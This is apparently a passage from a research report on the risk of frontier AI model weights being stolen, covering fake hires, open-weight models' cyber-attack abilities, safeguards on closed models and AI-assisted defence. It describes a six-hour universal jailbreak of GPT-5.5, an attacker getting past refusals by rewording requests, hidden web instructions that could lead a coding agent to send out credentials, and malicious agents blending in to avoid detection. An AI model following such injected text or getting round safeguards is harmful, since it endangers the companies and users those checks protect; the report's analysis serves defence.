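### Spotting a false candidate

In June 2025, Nisos caught a suspected North Korean worker who had applied to the company for a remote job as an AI architect. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* lists what gave the applicant away. The CV copied the job advert almost word for word and included tools that hadn't existed when the applicant supposedly used them. The applicant also had a brand new email address and several conflicting CVs online. Nisos' *Exposing a Fraudulent DPRK Candidate* (2026) says the company combined background research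 with targeted interview questions.

In another case, security researchers invented a cryptocurrency company and hired three people they believed were North Korean. The Hacker News' *Researchers Built a Fake Crypto Startup* (2026) reports that one of them claimed to live in Texas but sent a Californian driving licence and details of a New York bank account. The licence image also carried an invisible watermark that Google adds to images its AI tools create or edit. A more careful forger could avoid that watermark, and a chatbot could have warned the applicant about the conflicting addresses. Checks for such flaws work best against people who apply in bulk and don't have time to perfect each identity.

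These cases can't show how often interviewers or detection software miss a live deepfake, because companies mostly learn about the fake candidates they catch. They also can't show how many genuine applicants the same checks would reject.

Deepfake detection software can flag far more genuine candidates than fake ones, because fake candidates are rare. As a made-up example, suppose a company interviews 10,000 people, ten of whom use deepfakes. Software that catches 90 percent of deepfakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine candidates would flag nine of the ten, along with about 500 genuine candidates. Fewer than 2 percent of those flagged would be using deepfakes, so rejecting them all would be unfair, but the company could ask them for stronger proof of identity. The software would also miss anyone who appeared with their real face and a doctored document.

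Meeting candidates in person deals with both problems, because a deepfake works only on a screen and a worker in North Korea can't come to an office in San Francisco. A willing accomplice can still help a fake candidate get hired. Nisos found that some Americans posed as the employee while a North Korean did the work. Such an accomplice could attend an in-person interview and collect a laptop, but would also have to talk convincingly about the job. This is harder for more specialised jobs, at least when the accomplice can't read answers off a screen.

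Government employers seem harder to fool. The IRS says workers in the Chapman scheme also tried to get jobs at two US government agencies but were "generally unsuccessful". Two agencies are a small sample, but the contrast with the 309 companies that were fooled suggests that stricter vetting helps.

### From a job to the weights

Most false employees wanted wages, and a worker who steals files risks losing the salary, so the small number of known thefts doesn't show that they can't steal. The cell that Nisos tracked even avoided cybersecurity jobs because those jobs might have exposed it. Conant and Tilley worry that, as more employers learn to spot these workers, North Korea's spies and ransomware groups could use the same hiring methods to steal data instead. They saw early signs of this in 2025.

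But an attacker who gets hired still needs access to the weights. VPNCentral's *Microsoft says Jasper Sleet uses fake IT worker identities* reports that such hires can typically reach Teams messages, shared files, email and payroll systems. This is similar to what Cathedral's agents reached at Anthropic. If 40 of a company's 4,000 employees can read the weights, as in the earlier example, a hire into a random job has a 1 percent chance of being one of them. A remote newcomer's chance is probably lower.

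RAND's measures for SL3 make even those 40 jobs less useful to a thief. They include multiparty authorisation, so one person can't approve a sensitive action alone. An attacker would have to place a second person, trick a colleague into approving the request, or find a way round the rule. These measures protect against any insider, however that person got the job. A company that had fully reached SL3 would therefore have some protection if gangs got better at placing candidates, even though RAND's specific defences against placement start at SL4.

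A false employee could also use an AI agent to attack from the inside. The ranges on which agents do best, such as Zero Energy, start them on a machine that can already reach the network, and a new employee has that plus a valid login. This may be the most realistic way for a group with little hacking skill to benefit from placing a candidate, because the agent can do the hacking once the hire has access. As of March 2026, Microsoft (2026) had seen groups experimenting with agents but not using them at scale, partly because the agents were unreliable and increased the risk of getting caught.

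The employer has an advantage because it controls the laptop and can monitor it. DTEX found North Korean workers partly through unusual login times. An agent that scans the network from a new employee's account could look even more unusual.

Some of RAND's experts sound much more worried about human routes than the 2024 scores suggest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts rated human intelligence threats (attacks that work through people) as highly feasible for every class from OC1 to OC5. But those experts were judging the theft of research insights, which someone can give away in a short conversation. The examples they list as feasible even for amateurs include former employees and tricking staff, but not candidate placement.

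The experts also gave yes-or-no answers, which the researchers converted to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means that many experts thought an attack was feasible, not necessarily that it would usually succeed. The result gives AI companies good reason to take staff security seriously, but it doesn't show that an amateur could get someone hired and steal the weights.

For companies that need more protection, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend screening new hires and dividing research into compartments, so that a planted employee can reach only one part of it. They admit that such employees are still hard to detect. Their strictest level requires cleared staff for some work, which they call a more direct but still imperfect defence.

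### Bribery, extortion and recruiting staff

Attackers can also bribe or extort people who already work at the company. RAND scored both methods 1 for amateurs and lone professionals, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. AI probably changes these scores less than it changes those for candidate placement.

AI can help an attacker identify unhappy employees and write a convincing pitch to recruit them. RAND points out that attackers can hide who they are and adapt their story to the employee's beliefs, for example by telling someone who wants slower AI progress that the plan will slow it down. AI could also help with phishing or cloning a manager's voice, but those attacks trick employees who don't mean to help, and RAND counts them separately as social engineering.

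The employee still has to agree to a bribe or believe a threat, and could report either. A lone professional's entire $10,000 budget is unlikely to tempt a well-paid researcher to risk prison. Threats can be much cheaper. RAND notes that even minor criminals can find out where someone lives and threaten to stab them, and they could do that before AI. The risk of arrest and an unwillingness to hurt people probably hold most weak attackers back, and AI does little to change either.

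## Open-weight and jailbroken models as attack tools

Bribes and threats work much as they did before AI, but an attacker's success in breaking in over the network depends on which AI models they can use. The companies with the strongest models try to stop criminals from using them to hack. Open-weight models have far weaker safeguards, and since November 2026 the best of them has been about as good at attacking simulated company networks as a leading closed model from June.

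### Why safeguards don't survive publication

A company that keeps its weights private controls the servers that run the model. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests and use separate programs, called classifiers, to screen each request for signs of misuse. It can also monitor accounts, ban users, and offer its strongest model only to vetted customers. If someone gets around a safeguard, the company can fix it or withdraw the model.

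All of these except the trained refusals depend on controlling access. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, explains that a developer who publishes weights can no longer limit how fast people use the model, monitor what they do with it, or easily trace an attack back to it. The refusals come with the weights, but users can often train them away for a small fraction of what the model cost to build. Nobody can recall the published copies. De Gregorio notes that a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for AI developers referred to RAND's SL3 for protecting weights, which doesn't help once weights are public.

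A developer can instead try to leave the hacking ability out. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried this in October 2026 with its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot removed security-related material from two stages of training and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested whether the model could write exploits for recently disclosed flaws, given the source code and a short hint. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, and the published version solved 81 percent. The published version failed twice as often, but an attacker would hardly notice the difference. Much of the ability apparently comes from learning to program, and Moonshot can't remove that training without making the model useless for its main purpose.

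### How far open models trail closed ones

The best estimate of how long open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber capability comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave them tests that closed models had already taken, found the closed models with the most similar results, and counted the months between the release dates.

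The first test used 70 of AISI's narrow tasks: 18 for technical non-experts, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and eight for experts. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The second test was The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Each model had ten runs and up to 100 million tokens per run.

| Open model | Closest match on the narrow tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
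|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, four months older | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, almost seven months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5, five months older | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, seven months older |

AISI concluded that open models trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The four-to-seven-month range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was already behind the frontier at release, so V4-Pro's lag there was longer than seven months.

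AISI treats the results on simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than narrow tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't keep following a long plan. The narrow tasks are also limited evidence, because only eight of them test expert skills. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

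The lag depends on what testers measure. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, put V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier across five subject areas, compared with AISI's five months on narrow cyber tasks. The same lag means a bigger difference in ability when the frontier moves faster. If closed models' time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model four months behind can handle tasks about 55 percent as long as the frontier models can, and one seven months behind about 36 percent as long.

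### What an amateur's $1,000 buys

Open models can be very cheap to run. AISI estimated what a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones would cost at the developers' advertised prices. An OC1 attacker who spent the whole $1,000 budget on such runs could afford this many:

| Model | Cost per run | Runs for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | About $85 | 11 |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 | 21 |
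| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | 840 |

But none of these models completed The Last Ones in AISI's tests, and the cheapest model made the least progress.

Whether 840 attempts help an attacker depends on why the model fails. If each run has an independent 1 in 500 chance of success, 840 runs have about an 81 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.998⁸⁴⁰). But if the model can't do one of the steps, all 840 runs will fail at that step. AISI's ten runs are too few to distinguish these cases, because a model with a 1 in 500 chance would fail all ten 98 percent of the time. On a real network, defenders would also have hundreds of chances to notice the failed attempts.

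The saving is more useful on tasks that the cheap model can do. On narrow tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker could use V4-Pro for routine work, such as sorting through scan results, and use the expensive model only for the hard steps.

### Whether open models have matched the jump of April 2026

AISI warned in July that its results didn't show whether open models would match the large improvements that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had brought in April. Moonshot's Kimi K3, also released in July, gave an early indication. CAISI (2026) and AISI tested it together and found that it completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. TechInformed notes that later steps take more work and specialist knowledge,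 so K3's average run was further from completion than the step count suggests.

K3 did much worse at writing exploits. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run code of the attacker's choosing, the most serious result. The leading American models did so on an average of 20 flaws. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the weakness, since closed models block many of the answers that a model trained on their outputs would need to learn from.

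Commentators also thought that open models were worse at long attacks than their scores on short tasks implied. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that K3 could solve some long scenarios that no publicly evaluated model could solve at the end of 2025. But the best closed models were still more reliable and efficient over long operations, and recovered better from setbacks. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, argued that open models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well. Anthropic competes with these models, but AISI's results on The Last Ones were consistent with Clark's argument.

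Kimi K3.1 Pro has since closed much of that gap. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tests it against Anthropic's strongest model of June 2026 on three harder simulated networks. The detailed results below come from Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026).

| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
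| Doing Life: the agent starts inside a small network with antivirus on every machine | 3 of 10 runs complete | 2 of 10 runs complete |
| Doing Life Advanced: the agent starts outside, with no login, and the machines are patched | 1 of 10 runs complete | No complete run; reached step 21 of 23 at best |
| Zero Energy: no planted attack route | No complete run in 12 | No complete run in 12 |

On simulated networks, open models have caught up with the spring's jump. K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months after Mythos 5, within AISI's range of four to seven months. The second row matters most for weight theft because it shows an open model breaking in from outside and completing the whole attack, whereas AISI's earlier networks gave the agent a starting point inside. However, AISI had deliberately left a vulnerable website for the model to find.

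As on The Last Ones, there were no active defenders. The samples are small, so one success in ten is compatible with a true rate from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. AISI didn't test exploit writing. Moonshot's 81 percent result suggests that K3.1 Pro is good at it, but Moonshot ran that test itself, and the tasks included hints.

Each successful run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, an amateur's $1,000 would buy 23 attempts, and a success would cost on average about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the harder version. Failed runs may well cost more, because an agent that gets stuck can keep going until it uses up its allowance. Even so, an amateur could now probably afford to take over a network like these. The results for the open models AISI tested in July did not support that conclusion.

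### Getting round the safeguards on closed models

Attackers who want to use a stronger model than K3.1 Pro have to get past the stronger model's safeguards. The Decoder reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that defeated the safeguards on every malicious cyber request AISI tried, including tasks for agents. The jailbreak took six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

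Six hours is very little for a state or a gang, but AISI's testers are specialists, and an amateur might never find such a technique. Closed models' safeguards therefore hold back the weakest attackers most. That protection disappears if someone shares a working jailbreak, at least until the company blocks it.

The attacker in the OALABS logs used a simpler method, making his requests sound like legitimate work. Uren reports that in more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and that the attacker got what he wanted each time by rewording the request. Those models date from late 2025, and Anthropic's newer public models block far more. But as Uren explains, a professional tester and a criminal may still ask for exactly the same thing, so a model can't tell them apart without more information about the user. Stricter blocks therefore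 stop more legitimate testers as well as more criminals.

Stolen accounts, like the API keys the hacktivist used, let attackers get around bans and identity checks. An ordinary account still has the usual refusals and classifiers, so stealing one helps less than stealing an account with vetted access. Attackers who hijack a server running an open-weight model avoid all these controls, because no AI company screens their requests. The public cases don't show how often either method succeeds.

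Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models away from criminals is an "unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on better security. That may be right in the long run, but a safeguard that holds for five months gives defenders that much more time to find and patch flaws.

### Running a large model privately

The low prices come from companies that host open models, and those companies can keep logs and ban users. An attacker who wants privacy, or wants to retrain the model, has to run it on hardware they control.

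That takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro is based, has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), according to Maier. At four bits each, they need 1.4 terabytes of memory, or at least 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses only 49 billion of them at a time, according to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026). Using fewer parameters at a time reduces the computing needed for each word, but the whole model still has to be in memory.

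Suppose an attacker rents the 18 chips at an invented price of $3 per chip per hour, or $54 an hour in total. Each class's whole budget would then last this long:

| Class | Budget | Time with a private copy |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | $1,000 | About 18 hours |
| OC2 | $10,000 | About eight days |
| OC3 | $1 million | About two years |

One copy of a model can run many agents at once, so 18 hours of use could still produce a lot of work. But a gang could keep a private copy running for its whole operation. An amateur would have to finish within a day, send requests through someone else's servers, steal computing time, or use a smaller model.

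*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) cites recent research in which small, locally run models achieved competitive results in attack testing. Schneier points to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model found flaws as well as Mythos Preview did, but needed more supporting structure from its user. The user has to know what structure to provide, so small models are probably more useful to OC2 professionals than to amateurs.

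### The case for publishing weights

Open weights also help defenders. A bank can run an open model on its own machines to check private code without sending it to an AI company. It can also adapt the model to its systems and rely on it not to change or disappear. Uren reports that vulnerability researchers are getting better at finding bugs with open models, even ones weaker than frontier models. These researchers also don't have to prove to a company that their work is legitimate. Safety researchers need access to weights for some kinds of work, including some of AISI's.

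Moonshot argues that open access helps teams check old code that rarely gets a security review, and that hacking ability should spread gradually. It also says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, so publishing it doesn't extend what AI can do. But those closed models have safeguards, and K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, so its release did extend what people could do without safeguards.

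Happe and colleagues expect AI agents to favour attackers in the short term, though the agents may eventually give many more people good defensive tools. Attackers could plausibly benefit first because they can use a new model the day it comes out, while defenders still have to get patches written and installed. Publishing weights therefore does less harm if defenders have already spent several months using a closed model of similar ability. De Gregorio would restrict specific dangerous abilities, such as reliably writing exploits for critical flaws, and leave the rest of a model open. Moonshot's experiment shows how hard it is to separate dangerous abilities from the rest of a model.

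### How one theft could lead to others

A thief who stole a frontier model would avoid both the lag of open models behind closed ones and the safeguards. The Zero Energy network shows how much a thief might gain. K3.1 Pro never completed it. The two OpenAI models that did so in AISI's tests had their safeguards turned off, which is close to how a thief could run them. According to Faisal, AISI expects open models to reach the level of today's closed frontier models during 2027.

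A thief would gain even more time by stealing a model before its release. Suppose a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and open models catch up five months after the release. Someone who copies the weights on the first day of internal use is eight months ahead of everyone who waits for an open model.

The thief could use those months to attack other AI companies, so one theft could make the next easier. But the thief needs the hardware to run the model, and a group that can steal frontier weights is probably strong already, so the first theft mainly helps a strong attacker. A better model also helps little against barriers that don't depend on hacking skill, such as a tight limit on outgoing data.

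Weaker attackers would benefit if whoever stole a frontier model's weights sold them, shared them or lost control of them. If the weights of a model like GPT-6.2 Astra ended up on a public forum, as those of Meta's LLaMA did, anyone who could rent enough chips could use the model to attack every other frontier developer. Each company's security therefore depends partly on how well its competitors protect their weights.

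## Defenders using the same AI

Most tests of AI hacking leave out AI-equipped defenders. RAND's scores are also based on a target with only commonly available security. If AI improves that security, a theft that was feasible for a gang in 2024 might now require a state. Defences already make a large difference in ordinary hacking. *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (Geller, 2026) describes two simulated attacks by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, which attributed their different outcomes to security hurdles.

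### AISI's search of its own platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how its staff spent two weeks using several frontier models to look for weaknesses in AISI's cloud research platform. They searched a staging copy, which held no real data but had the same detection systems as the live platform. They assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to one virtual machine and wanted other researchers' data or credentials. A weight thief who had stolen a researcher's login would have that access, as would a disgruntled researcher.

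The staff tried three methods. They gave a coding agent the platform's source code to review, let an agent attack the staging copy by itself, and had a security researcher direct a model and approve each of its actions.

The code review was the easiest to set up and produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical", but many of the problems were less serious than the model's ratings or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate design choices, and others already had protection elsewhere in the code. Only the most experienced engineers could sort the reports, so this method took the most staff time.

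The other two methods both uncovered a serious flaw in how the platform kept its users apart. An ordinary user could chain five steps to reach other people's work and data without the victims doing anything. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the attack for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. AISI has fixed the flaw, but an attacker with a researcher's login could have searched for it just as cheaply.

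AISI found that the models had different strengths, and it didn't rank them. It reported that every model found something worth fixing, but only the most capable could chain several flaws together. Both defenders and attackers can therefore benefit without the best model.

A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system, with sensors on the machines, flagged some of the aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to assume credentials. AISI doesn't report whether those alerts came early enough to stop the five-step attack.

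### From findings to fixes

The British government ran a larger trial on its public code. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly hackathons involving nine government organisations. The teams reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding before staff time. The total includes some weaknesses that departments already knew about and had covered with other protections. Departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and saw no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

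In one case, an outsider could have posted a specially written comment on a proposed code change and made the government's automation run it as code. That could have exposed the automation's access tokens and let the outsider tamper with the software. AI companies also publish code and automate its release, so a similar flaw could give a thief initial access to their systems and useful credentials.

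The Government Cyber Coordination Centre concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how teams used it. One team passed each repository through six AI stages, each challenging the one before, and then had a person check every line. Agents still produced findings far faster than people could confirm them, and every confirmed flaw had to go through the usual patching process.

OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* gives the most detailed figures from a frontier developer. OpenAI had more than 250 people searching for and fixing flaws across over 100 service areas, and they closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Agents identified 37 percent of findings as duplicates. They tried to reproduce findings in isolated copies of OpenAI's systems and succeeded with 19.5 percent. After this check, the false-positive rate was 0.81 percent. Agents wrote all the patches,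 and OpenAI had to undo about one in 190.

Those are good results, but they don't include the total number of findings or how long the fixes took. Some of the findings that agents couldn't reproduce may also have been real. A low rollback rate suggests that patches rarely broke anything, but it doesn't show that they fixed the flaws. OpenAI also found that some patches engineers had added to the code were not yet running on its machines, and an attacker can use a flaw until its fix is running. OpenAI sells the tools it used, so it has a reason to report good results, but it also admitted that it had dozens of urgent issues open.

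OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* says the financial technology company Ramp used AI agents to fix about 100 issues in six days, with people reviewing the changes.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether defenders' use of the same AI hurts attackers. It compares Chinese technology firms that couldn't use Claude Mythos Preview with 13 organisations that had early access through Project Glasswing, including Anthropic, Google and Amazon's cloud business. The Glasswing organisations more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms, and took no longer to fix reported flaws. The share of their vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4 percent.

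That fall came from a rise in disclosures, while the number of exploited vulnerabilities didn't change. For example, if a company goes from disclosing 1,000 vulnerabilities to disclosing 2,500, and attackers exploit 14 both times, the exploited share falls by 60 percent, from 1.4 to 0.56 percent, even though attackers are doing just as well. The extra disclosures apparently didn't help attackers, which was a real worry, but the result is weaker evidence that defenders removed vulnerabilities that attackers would have used. Mosk also couldn't see whether customers installed the patches.

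### Alerts and incident response

Finding flaws early doesn't help once an intruder is inside, so defenders also use AI to sort security alerts. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, says AI now sorts almost all of the company's initial security alerts before a person gets involved. OpenAI is connecting more of these alerts to limited automatic responses, while people still make the decisions with the biggest consequences. The security company Rapid7 says using GPT-5.5 for initial sorting helped cut the time its analysts spent on one kind of wasted investigation by 25 percent. Neither company says how often its AI dismisses a real attack, which is the figure that matters most for weight theft.

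Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) cite research suggesting that modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce an attacker's chance of success. In the earlier example of a 32-step attack, raising the risk of being shut out at each step from 1 to 5 percent cut the attacker's chance of getting through all 32 steps without being shut out from about 72 to 19 percent.

But AI attackers may be harder to spot. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect them to vary their methods, so that a pattern learned from one attack won't help defenders spot the next, and to keep their activity below the level that triggers an alarm.

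Someone also has to act on the alert. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) notes that incident response still relies heavily on manual work, which can be slow. At Hugging Face, AI spotted the intruding agents, but only after they had been spreading for a weekend. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation in which language models struggled with complex incidents unless they had structured reasoning, tools and human help. Newer models can probably do better, but there is much less public evidence of AI containing intrusions than of AI carrying them out.

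### Who gains more from better AI

Researchers call this the offence-defence balance, meaning how much each side has to invest to win. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* credits Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) with applying the idea to cybersecurity and examining what happens when both sides invest more. A toy model shows why the balance can change as AI improves.

Suppose a company's systems contain ten flaws. An attacker finds each one with probability p, and the company independently finds and fixes each one in time with probability q. The attacker can then use an average of 10 × p × (1 − q) flaws.

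| Attacker finds | Company finds and fixes in time | Usable flaws, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 50% | 50% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 90% | 90% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 50% | 90% | 0.5 | 40% |
| 50% | 45% | 2.75 | 96% |

If both sides go from finding 10 percent of the flaws to finding 50 percent, the attacker gains. If both then reach 90 percent, the company recovers what it lost. In the fourth row, the company has a better model than the attacker and finds 90 percent of the flaws. In the last row, it still finds 90 percent but fixes only half of those in time, which cancels out the benefit of the better model.

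Two searches with similar AI tend to find the same flaws, as the growing number of duplicates in Anthropic's reports suggests. A company that searches first may therefore leave fewer flaws for the attacker to find than the table implies.

OpenAI argues that defenders start ahead because their agents can read the company's source code, and because defenders can use frontier models before attackers have equally good open-weight models. Access to code does help, but AISI's code review produced the noisiest results, and models found the serious flaw by working on the running system, which an attacker with a foothold can also do.

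There is more evidence that early access to better models helps defenders. Mosk cites ExploitBench results in which Mythos Preview achieved 57.2 percent of the attack goals, GPT-5.5 40.7 percent and the open-weight GLM-5.2 21.4 percent. Developers are still giving defenders special access. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model for finding and fixing flaws that the company released in November 2026 and offered to trusted defenders. The advantage lasts only until attackers get a comparable model, so a company has to deploy its fixes before then.

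Defenders also decide which networks connect to each other, how fast data can leave, and where to put decoys. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend decoy systems built to attract AI agents, since any activity on a machine that nobody should be using is suspicious. Defenders keep this advantage when the attacker gets a better model, although a better model might recognise the decoy.

Critics of defensive AI point to slow patching. The results above suggest that well-funded companies can speed up their own fixes, but they have less control over the software they buy. Anthropic had Mythos Preview before almost anyone else, yet Cathedral's agents still got in through products from Anthropic's suppliers. Project Glasswing may gradually reduce this problem, because its members make much of the software that other companies depend on. Mosk also found that after the launch, outside researchers who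 had worked only on Glasswing members' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many as before in other companies' code. Some suppliers are therefore getting more scrutiny from researchers displaced by AI from their usual work.

An attacker needs only one way in, so a defender has to close them all. In the fourth row of the table, the company fixes 90 percent of its flaws and still has a 40 percent chance of leaving one the attacker can use. But a flaw at the edge of the network doesn't give anyone the weights. If the attacker has to get through several layers, defenders need to catch only one of the steps.

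*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested the balance directly by having AI agents attack and defend in live contests. When a defence counted only if the service stayed up, there was no statistically significant difference between how well the agents defended and how well they broke in. The trial was small, though, and could easily have missed a real difference. The contests also lasted 15 minutes, too short for most multi-stage attacks to finish, whereas someone stealing weights can take days or months.

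### Why an AI developer is an unusual defender

A frontier developer can use its strongest models before anyone can buy them and has the computing power to run them constantly. The £13,000 that the British government spent is trivial for such a company. OpenAI is also using models to automate tests of its network isolation, which should stop an intruder in a business system from reaching research servers. Few other companies could afford to run such tests all the time.

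But AI developers also change their systems quickly. A new training cluster or a rushed permissions change can open a path that wasn't there at the last scan. Brockman admits that AI agents also got into OpenAI's research infrastructure in the Hugging Face incident, and that the company had underestimated what its models could do. The agents combined unknown flaws with passwords leaked online. Even with the strongest models, OpenAI evidently hadn't found these openings first.

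The many AI agents inside these companies create another problem. Meserole warns about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. A coding agent that reads web pages, opens private repositories and sends requests over the internet has all three. An attacker could hide instructions in a web page and try to make the agent send out its credentials, without exploiting any software flaw. Companies can reduce the risk by never giving one agent all three abilities, but this makes the agent less useful.

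Internal agents also make it harder to recognise an intruder. A security team might investigate an employee's account that ran thousands of commands at three in the morning, but that is normal activity for a research agent. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that malicious agents could blend in with legitimate ones. Security agents add to the risk, because a system that can inspect every server and map every path to the weights would be very useful to a thief.

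### Which attackers AI defence stops

AI defence probably works best against amateurs and lone professionals attacking from outside. These attackers mostly depend on public or open-weight models, so a developer can search its own systems for flaws with a stronger model months before they can. They also have little time to wait for a new flaw to appear. This protection depends on the developer deploying its fixes, and it is weaker against an attacker who has stolen access to a model restricted to vetted users.

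Criminal gangs are harder to stop. They can wait months for a flaw in a supplier's product, and they have experienced people who can steer an agent away from actions likely to raise an alarm. Anthropic's monitoring did flag some of Cathedral's activity, but Cathedral had less reason to hide than a gang would. Insiders are the other half of OC3, and how hard they are to stop depends on their permissions. AISI's search closed a path that would have let an ordinary researcher read other people's data, but it would not have stopped a researcher whose job already includes reading the weights.

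Nobody outside government can say how well AI defence works against state attackers. These attackers may have unpublished techniques, and they can use planted employees or compromised suppliers, which a scan of the company's code won't reveal.

For both gangs and states, we lack a measurement of how often a security team with good AI catches a frontier agent that is trying to hide, and how quickly it shuts the agent out. Zero Energy can't provide one because, as Zorz notes, the network had automatic protection on its machines but no people or AI responding to incidents. Running GPT-6.2 Astra on the same network against a staffed, AI-assisted security team would be a much better test of what a real developer could withstand.

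## Which theft routes AI opens to weaker attackers

A theft route has moved to weaker attackers if they now have the chance of success that only a stronger class of attacker had in 2024. The placements below start from RAND's scores for its 38 attack vectors. They are judgements based on trials, tests and real attacks since then, not the results of another expert survey. Like RAND's scores, each placement is for one operation against an average technology company, which is usually easier to break into than a frontier AI developer. The placements also assume that the attacker has an AI agent about as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download.

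On these assumptions, AI mainly increases the number and quality of attempts on six vectors that were already open to amateurs. It improves weaker attackers' odds on 13 others and has barely changed another 18. The last vector, distillation, needs separate treatment because it copies a model's abilities without a break-in.

### Routes already open to amateurs

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | What AI adds (judgement) |
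|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | Many more tailored messages and calls |
| Using exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | Faster searches of leaks, apps and code |
| Guessing or cracking passwords | 2 | 2 | 3 | Very little |
| Exploiting a misconfigured system | 2 | 2 | 3 | A more thorough search, repeated often |
| Finding a poorly guarded extra copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | A faster search once inside |
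| Writing a prompt that makes a model run the attacker's code | 2 | 3 | 4 | More targets, because companies run more agents |

OC1 is the weakest attacker class, so AI can't open these vectors to a weaker one. It can still increase the number of attempts and the share that succeed.

Exposed credentials are logins or keys that someone has left in public code, an app or a leaked database. The ShinyHunters affiliate's search of 1.8 million Android apps shows how large a search for them can now be. There is strong evidence that AI speeds up these searches, but they can only find credentials that a company has leaked.

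RAND scores misconfiguration no higher than 3, even for the top state programmes. This suggests success depends more on whether the company has made an exploitable mistake than on the attacker's skill. An AI agent can check for mistakes every hour, including ones that last only a day. AISI's search of its own cloud platform found a five-step attack for under £150, but it started with a researcher's access, which an outside amateur would first have to get.

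Before AI agents worked well, RAND estimated that amateurs had a 40 to 60 percent chance of succeeding at social engineering (tricking people). A language model can now read an employee's public posts, write a message that fits their job, and keep up the conversation for days. Voice cloning lets an attacker phone the IT help desk and sound like a manager whose conference talks are online.

Small improvements in phishing messages add up across many targets. Suppose 40 employees can read the weights, and a generic message has a 1 percent chance of fooling each of them. The chance of fooling at least one is about 33 percent. If tailored messages work 5 percent of the time, that chance rises to about 87 percent. The real figures would be lower, because one suspicious employee can warn the others.

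The least certain part of this judgement is how much AI affects real phishing and phone fraud. Murray and colleagues found that amateur phishers gained the most, but that finding came from simulated experts. The hiring frauds show that people use disguised voices and false faces, but not how often these fool anyone. But the placement doesn't depend on these figures, because RAND's score already put social engineering within an amateur's reach.

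Physical security keys block many of these attacks because they won't approve a login on a fake website. An attacker may then try to talk the help desk into registering a new key, and a cloned voice would be most useful there.

### Routes that are moving down

The first three columns of scores are RAND's. The last two columns are judgements.

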